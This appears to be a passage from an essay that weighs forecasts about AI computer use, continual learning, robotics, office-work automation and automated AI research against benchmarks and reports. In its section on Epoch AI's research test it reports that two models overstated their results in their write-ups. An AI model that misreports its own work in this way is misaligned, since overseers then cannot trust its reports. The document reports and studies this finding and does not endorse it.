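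Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, are more encouraging. The benchmark has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, including the image editor GIMP. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 72.7% for Opus 4.6 on a revised version of the benchmark. An agent that sees images poorly can also edit them by writing a script, though Patel presumably wanted it to use the program as he would.

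The Photoshop forecast probably came true in the sense that a model could do the task, although nobody seems to have published a test of that exact task. "Totally solved" is a much higher bar for booking flights. An agent that fails at a quarter of its tasks may be fine for drafting a photo edit, which the user can reject, but a wrong date on a ticket costs money. Websites also add obstacles such as cookie pop-ups, which Bricken mentioned even as he praised an internal demonstration that had planned a camping trip for him.

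Douglas was more careful about taxes. He didn't expect a model to do them with a high degree of trust by May 2026, although he thought it could click through TurboTax, a tax-filing program. He said that whether a model could do them by the end of 2026 depended on whether anyone at a laboratory cared enough to train for it. He did say "Absolutely" to models reliably filling in receipts and company expense reports by then. That forecast was about reliability, and no public figures measure how reliably models do these tasks.

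Douglas explained the condition about caring by saying that laboratories were far from perfect and had too few people for all the obvious work. He said it made sense to assign the next researcher to coding, which was immensely valuable and easier to improve. He added that researchers like to work on the kinds of intelligence they respect, and that they are impressed by a model that beats them at a mathematics competition but not by one that builds a better Excel spreadsheet.

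This is believable, and the rise in OSWorld scores suggests that effort does improve results. But making the forecast conditional on effort makes it hard to prove wrong, because if models can't do taxes, the failure can be blamed on a lack of effort rather than on the technology. Patel objected at once that this was not a real prediction. Douglas didn't attach the condition to his Photoshop and flight forecasts, so it can't excuse them. Poor perception is also a technical weakness, which is at least some evidence that computer use differs from coding in more than the attention it gets.

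### Admitting uncertainty

Patel said that when he did someone's taxes, he would at least know what to ask, such as whether an Airbnb stay had been for work. He asked whether models would notice where they were unreliable and flag it. Douglas said they would by the end of 2026, but warned that doing it all the time would be "somewhat tricky".

He didn't say how often a model should get this right, so nobody can score the forecast as worded. A quiz can measure part of the skill. The tester takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share of them on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. If two models each fail to answer 40 questions correctly, and one guesses on 60% of them and the other on 5%, the first gives 24 wrong answers and the second gives two.

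A low guessing rate is probably necessary for what Patel wanted, but it is far from sufficient, because expense reports require more than quiz questions do. A quiz question has a one-fact answer, which the model can either supply or not. In the Airbnb case, only the traveller has the missing fact, and the receipt doesn't show that anything is missing. The model has to detect the ambiguity halfway through a long task and decide whether it matters enough to interrupt someone. Asking too often is also a failure, since people at Anthropic already keep their agents waiting.

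### Learning on the job

Patel thinks a major obstacle to replacing people with models is that models can't remember what they have been told the way a new employee can. An employee who asks about the Airbnb once will remember the answer. He told Douglas and Bricken that he had tried hard to use models for his podcast, but that they lacked something basic. People improve by practising, noticing what went wrong and adjusting, not by having their instructions rewritten. A model can become quite perceptive about what the user wants during a long session, but it loses all of that when the session ends.

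On No Priors in December 2025, Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In May he had said only that learning on the job would start to happen over the next year or two, and that the difficulty was more social than technical. His December forecast went further than Amodei's claim in August that Anthropic had some evidence the problem was easier than it looked. In June, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel had called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him.

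One approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes notes about the user's preferences and past mistakes, and the software adds the relevant ones to later prompts. This takes little compute, and a person can read and correct the notes. It works well for facts such as "this client wants invoices in euros", but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as Patel's sense of which part of an interview will make a good clip. Douglas said in May 2025 that companies had so far tried only this approach, and he left open whether good notes and a clever enough model would suffice.

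The alternative is to keep training the weights. Douglas imagined a user saying "No, not like that" and the system turning the remark into something the model could learn from. But a correction to one answer doesn't show how broadly it should apply. New training can also damage old skills, because the same weights serve many purposes. And giving every customer a different version would make it harder for a company to save money by running many customers' requests through the same weights at once.

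Notes are already in use, while weight updates for individual customers still look speculative. The startup Engram wants to train a team's knowledge into the model, giving it the kind of company knowledge a long-serving employee has. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* calls that idea contrarian. Patel has turned to the consequences of continual learning. His podcast released *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* in August 2026, and StationLM lists customer lock-in and the economics of running models among its subjects.

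Douglas didn't say what would count as success, so whether he was right depends on the standard used. If good notes count, he can claim considerable progress. But Patel's complaint was about lasting skill, and no one has publicly shown a leading model gaining that from ordinary work across many jobs. By that stricter standard, the forecast looks more likely to fail than succeed, with less than four weeks of 2026 left.

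### Robots

Douglas's other prediction on No Priors was that "robotics is going to start working much, much faster than people expect". Expectations at the time were fairly low. METR's researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, released in January 2026, Nikita Rudin, who runs Flexion Robotics, explained why even walking was far from solved. Robots learn quickly in simulation through reinforcement learning, but the real world differs from the simulator, and adding cameras makes it harder to transfer what they learned because real images are noisy.

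Even modest progress could count as a success against expectations that low. But Douglas didn't say whose expectations he meant, or what a robot would have to do to count as working. A robot that handles one part a minute and succeeds 95% of the time still fails about once every 20 minutes, so a factory manager would want to see months of unattended shifts before agreeing with him.

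## How soon does he expect AI to do office work and AI research?

In May 2025 Douglas told Patel that a drop-in white-collar worker was "very likely" within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five. He meant an AI system that an employer could put in an office job much as it would a new hire. The two-year mark is now less than six months away.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
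| Drop-in white-collar worker "very likely" | May 2025 | May 2027 |
| Inference compute runs badly short | May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Drop-in white-collar worker nearly certain | May 2025 | May 2030 |
| AI starts to affect the life sciences as it now affects software | August 2026 | February 2027 to August 2028 |
| AGI likely | August 2026 | "The next few years" |

The two forecasts from August 2026 come from the interview with Lonsdale. Huxiu prints them without naming the speaker, so either could be Marwell's rather than Douglas's. In the interview, AGI means AI that matches or beats everyone, including at physical work once robots are good enough.

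Douglas also said he would expect slower progress if agents still weren't even weakly robust at computer use by May 2026, which he would take as a sign that something about the task was strangely difficult. He allowed for another explanation, that laboratories might have assigned everyone to software. Computer use has improved a lot since he said this but still lags behind coding, so he has little reason to change his predicted dates in either direction.

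### If the algorithms stalled

The five-year forecast doesn't depend on new breakthroughs. Douglas argued that even if algorithms stopped improving, existing methods could automate white-collar work given enough of the right data, and that companies would pay for the data because it would cost far less than the salaries are worth. Bricken thought this would hold even if trainers had to teach the model each task individually.

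Suppose 100,000 people do a job that costs employers $70,000 a year per person, or $7 billion in total. If $500 million of training data enables a model to do a tenth of the work, then, ignoring the cost of running the model, the data saves $700 million a year and pays for itself in about nine months. For a job that only 2,000 people do, the same data would take more than 35 years to pay off. So the argument is strong for large occupations, but it holds for small ones only if skills carry over from one job to another.

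His forecast also assumes that companies can get the data. Patel asked whether Douglas meant screen recordings of people at work. Douglas said recordings would change which RL tasks were possible. A model that had learned from every office screen in America could get through long jobs from the start, so trainers could reward the outcome, such as whether a website stays up and people like it. Without the recordings, the model needs rewards for much smaller steps, which makes training slow and painful.

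Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs such data doesn't exist. The internet is full of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but has almost no step-by-step records of people doing these things. Code is an exception because the text programmers post online is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At $30 an hour, ten billion hours would cost $300 billion, which might be worth paying for a field as large as software but for few others.

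Reed accepts that AI companies could hire workers and record them, but expects this to be slow and expensive. Recording people who are already at work should cost far less, though their employers and clients may object. Reed mainly argues against the idea that AI sealed inside a data centre could become superhuman at everything, which Douglas's argument doesn't require.

Judging the work may be harder than recording it. Reed points out that on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. If grading is that unreliable in software, it will probably be worse for a sales pitch or a legal memo. Douglas would reward real outcomes instead, but the result of a sales pitch comes weeks later, from a real customer. Firms would have to use these agents before they were fully trained, so slow adoption would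 also slow the agents' learning.

Adoption has been uneven so far. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In a 2025 paper that used records from the payroll company ADP, they had found a 13% relative decline. Both figures are relative, so if the peers' employment had grown by 5%, a 19% gap would mean employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 15%.

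We would expect this gap if AI were taking over junior tasks, although other causes could contribute. A true drop-in worker should eventually reduce hiring of experienced staff too, but the researchers report no widespread displacement. Payroll records are better evidence of adoption than of ability, because firms may not yet have adopted a capable system that already exists. In June 2026 Amodei still expected AI to replace many entry-level office workers within one to five years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代最新访谈* (2026).

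### Why AI research suits reinforcement learning

Douglas calls machine-learning research "one of the easier things to RL on", once models are capable enough to carry out a researcher's ideas. The goal is a number, such as the loss, which measures how poor a model's predictions are in pre-training. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, also argues that research on AI capabilities has unusually clear measures of success. Lermen worries that safety research mostly lacks such measures, so automation could speed up capabilities research much more than safety research.

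The number is less reliable than it looks, because an affordable experiment measures the loss of a small model. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods that look better at small scale turn out worse at large scale. An AI trained to do research through small experiments could become very good at finding methods that don't scale.

Patel doubted that models would have the deep understanding that research needs. Douglas answered with the example of Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who helped invent the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Shazeer has said that only about 5% of his ideas work. Douglas said that an AI needn't match Shazeer's intuition, because making Shazeer 100 times faster would already be "kind of wild".

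Suppose a researcher tests 20 ideas a month and one works. An AI that works 100 times as fast, but whose ideas are half as likely to work, would test 2,000 and find 50 that work. If there are only enough chips for 20 tests a month, however, the AI finds one good idea every two months, half the human's rate. Intuition therefore matters most when compute is scarce, and Patel remarked that even Shazeer presumably lacks the compute to try all his ideas.

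In 2024 Douglas had put more weight on this limit. He told Patel in March of that year, while still at Google, that the Gemini programme would probably go about five times faster with ten times the compute. That makes speed proportional to compute to the power of 0.7. If research labour accounts for the rest, as in a standard economic model with two inputs, then

speed of progress = compute^0.7 × labour^0.3

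With the same chips, 100 times the labour then makes progress about four times as fast (100^0.3). Four years of progress in one year would still be extraordinary, but it is far less than a 100-fold speedup. This calculation is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from an offhand guess about one laboratory.

Eth and Davidson (2025) discuss the same limit in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and add that training each new model takes time. They mainly ask how much software improves when cumulative research effort doubles. If it improves by more than a factor of two, progress can keep accelerating without more chips.

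Research judgement is a separate difficulty. Patel contrasted two advances by DeepSeek. He thought the one that reduced how much data a model has to fetch from memory had taken conceptual insight. Douglas agreed with him that the other, which spread work evenly across parts of the model, had probably come from trying many things. Bricken thought Patel was underrating the models and described how the Claude agent that inspects other models had worked on one case. It noticed a sign of a strange preference for chocolate in a model and asked that model what to put in tomato soup, and the model answered chocolate. The agent had formed a hypothesis and devised a test for it, though on a small problem with a quick answer.

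### How much research can AI do now?

The strongest evidence for Douglas is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

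Huxiu reports that Amodei said in June that AI was raising research and development productivity by 20% to 30%. That is much less than a doubling, though productivity and the rate of improvement on tasks are different measures. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in its amended filing for the stock market listing that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

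*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the average probably overstates the agents' ability. If the odds of success rise by the same factor over the next seven months, the success rate will reach about 71% in May 2027. That is too low for an employer to let an agent do the work unsupervised, even in a field that suits AI unusually well.

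In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are poor evidence that they can invent one. The test covered only one research problem, and testing several might give a different result.

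These results fit Douglas's argument about Shazeer fairly well. Models that were poor at inventing methods still seem to have sped up research a great deal by doing the engineering. But human researchers still supplied much of the judgement, and nobody knows how far the speed-up can go before a lack of judgement or compute stops it. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% probability that AI research would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028, as Lermen notes.

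### Too few chips

Douglas also gave reasons to expect delays. In May 2025 Patel estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 10 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time. He expected 100 million by 2028, when limits on chip manufacturing might slow growth. By some estimates an H100 does about as much calculation as a human brain, so 100 million of them would allow 100 million AI workers. Douglas thought it "highly likely" that the computing power for running AI models would fall dramatically short in 2027 and 2028. He expected perhaps tens of millions of geniuses in a data centre, rather than a doubling of the world's population.

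His own arithmetic then produced a far larger number. He guessed that an H100 could run a fairly large model at 1,000 tokens a second, and Patel cited a paper that put human thought at about ten tokens a second. One chip would then equal 100 people, and 100 million chips would equal 10 billion people. Douglas accepted this only on the assumption that a model's token accomplishes as much as a person's. If an agent needs 100 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the total falls to 100 million people.

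Heavy use of AI seems to be expensive. By OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while an office worker on $60,000 a year earns about $250 per working day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, and ordinary office work may need fewer tokens than research. But if chips are scarce, they will go to the most valuable work first, and people could keep doing much office work even after models can do it. Douglas regarded the shortage as a fairly short delay while manufacturers build more factories.

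His other reason is the "this decade or bust" argument about training compute. Companies can increase training compute so quickly only because they start from a small share of the world's chips, electricity and money, and they can't keep up that pace after about 2030. Douglas therefore thinks transformative AI either will come from the current surge in compute or may take much longer.

Lermen combines two growth rates. Global AI compute has doubled about every seven months, and better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight. Together they double effective compute every 3.7 months, since 1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7. If the stock of chips stopped growing, effective compute would double only every eight months. If each tenfold increase in effective compute has the same chance of being enough, the chance of success per year would then fall by roughly half. It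 would fall further if finding better algorithms also requires more chips.

### The case for later dates

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accept the point about compute but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. As Patel summarised their case to Douglas, models are further than Douglas thinks from staying coherent over long tasks and from handling images and other media well. Earlier advances, such as reasoning, took many orders of magnitude more compute. If the remaining problems need as much again, growth in compute will run out before AI has solved them. They also co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they do not oppose the method itself.

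Erdil has since moved some way towards Douglas. Patel titled their joint episode in April 2025 *AGI is still 30 years away*. By November 2026, when Erdil was working at Google DeepMind, his median date for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, in which AI researchers improve AI enormously with a roughly fixed stock of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance above 50%. Their disagreement is largely about whether better software can make up for scarce compute, which is also the weak point in the argument about Shazeer.

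In March 2025 Anthropic gave the US government a more specific date, saying it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In autumn 2025 Ryan Greenblatt gave this a probability of about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could automate virtually all AI research and the vast majority of remote office jobs, and proposed to count the prediction as false if AI clearly couldn't do this at the start of July 2027.

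Greenblatt worked backwards to the milestones the company should expect. In March 2026, AI would complete most engineering tasks that take a person a day. By June it would complete most two-week tasks, and by September most tasks that take many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. The companies and tasks differ, but the shortfall is too large for those differences to explain. Progress has still been faster than the trend Greenblatt relied on, which pointed to a METR time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours in November, on harder tasks.

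Amodei now allows more time. In February 2026 he predicted a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — The highest-stakes financial model in history* (2026). That range runs to early 2029. Douglas's drop-in worker would not need to be as capable as a Nobel Prize winner, but May 2027 still looks too early for a system that could take over most office jobs. His 2030 date is much more plausible, since it allows three more years to collect data and improve algorithms.

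### What governments should do

Douglas wants governments to plan as though white-collar work will be automated. If it is, he expects compute to become the world's most valuable resource. He advised countries without leading AI companies to secure a supply of it, for instance by welcoming data centres on condition that local firms can use them. He also wants far more energy to power data centres, including from solar panels across parts of the desert.

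His main fear is a bad decade in which AI takes office jobs before robots and medical research have made life better. Patel thought ordinary people might do well in such a period, because their physical work would become more valuable alongside cheap AI labour. Douglas wants governments to shorten that period by investing in robotics and biology, and to share the gains broadly. He worries that people who happened to own shares or land before AGI will end up dramatically richer than everyone else. He also favours funding for AI safety institutes and alignment research. When Patel objected that a rich individual could do many of these things, Douglas agreed and cited compute instead.

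Douglas proposes that governments break their economies down into measurable tasks and track how well AI does them, as SWE-bench does for programming. This would warn them earlier than employment figures would. It might also speed up automation, because every AI lab could train its models to do well on a good public test of, for example, tax work.

Douglas told Lonsdale that slowing down AI development would require every country involved to take part and to be able to trust the others to comply. In May 2025 he had agreed with Patel that two rival national AI projects would be far worse than a free market. Trust between countries would be hard to build while Amodei, as Huxiu reports, calls for controls on AI chip exports to China and for the United States to keep its lead. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, both told Patel that if making superintelligence safe will take a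 global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.
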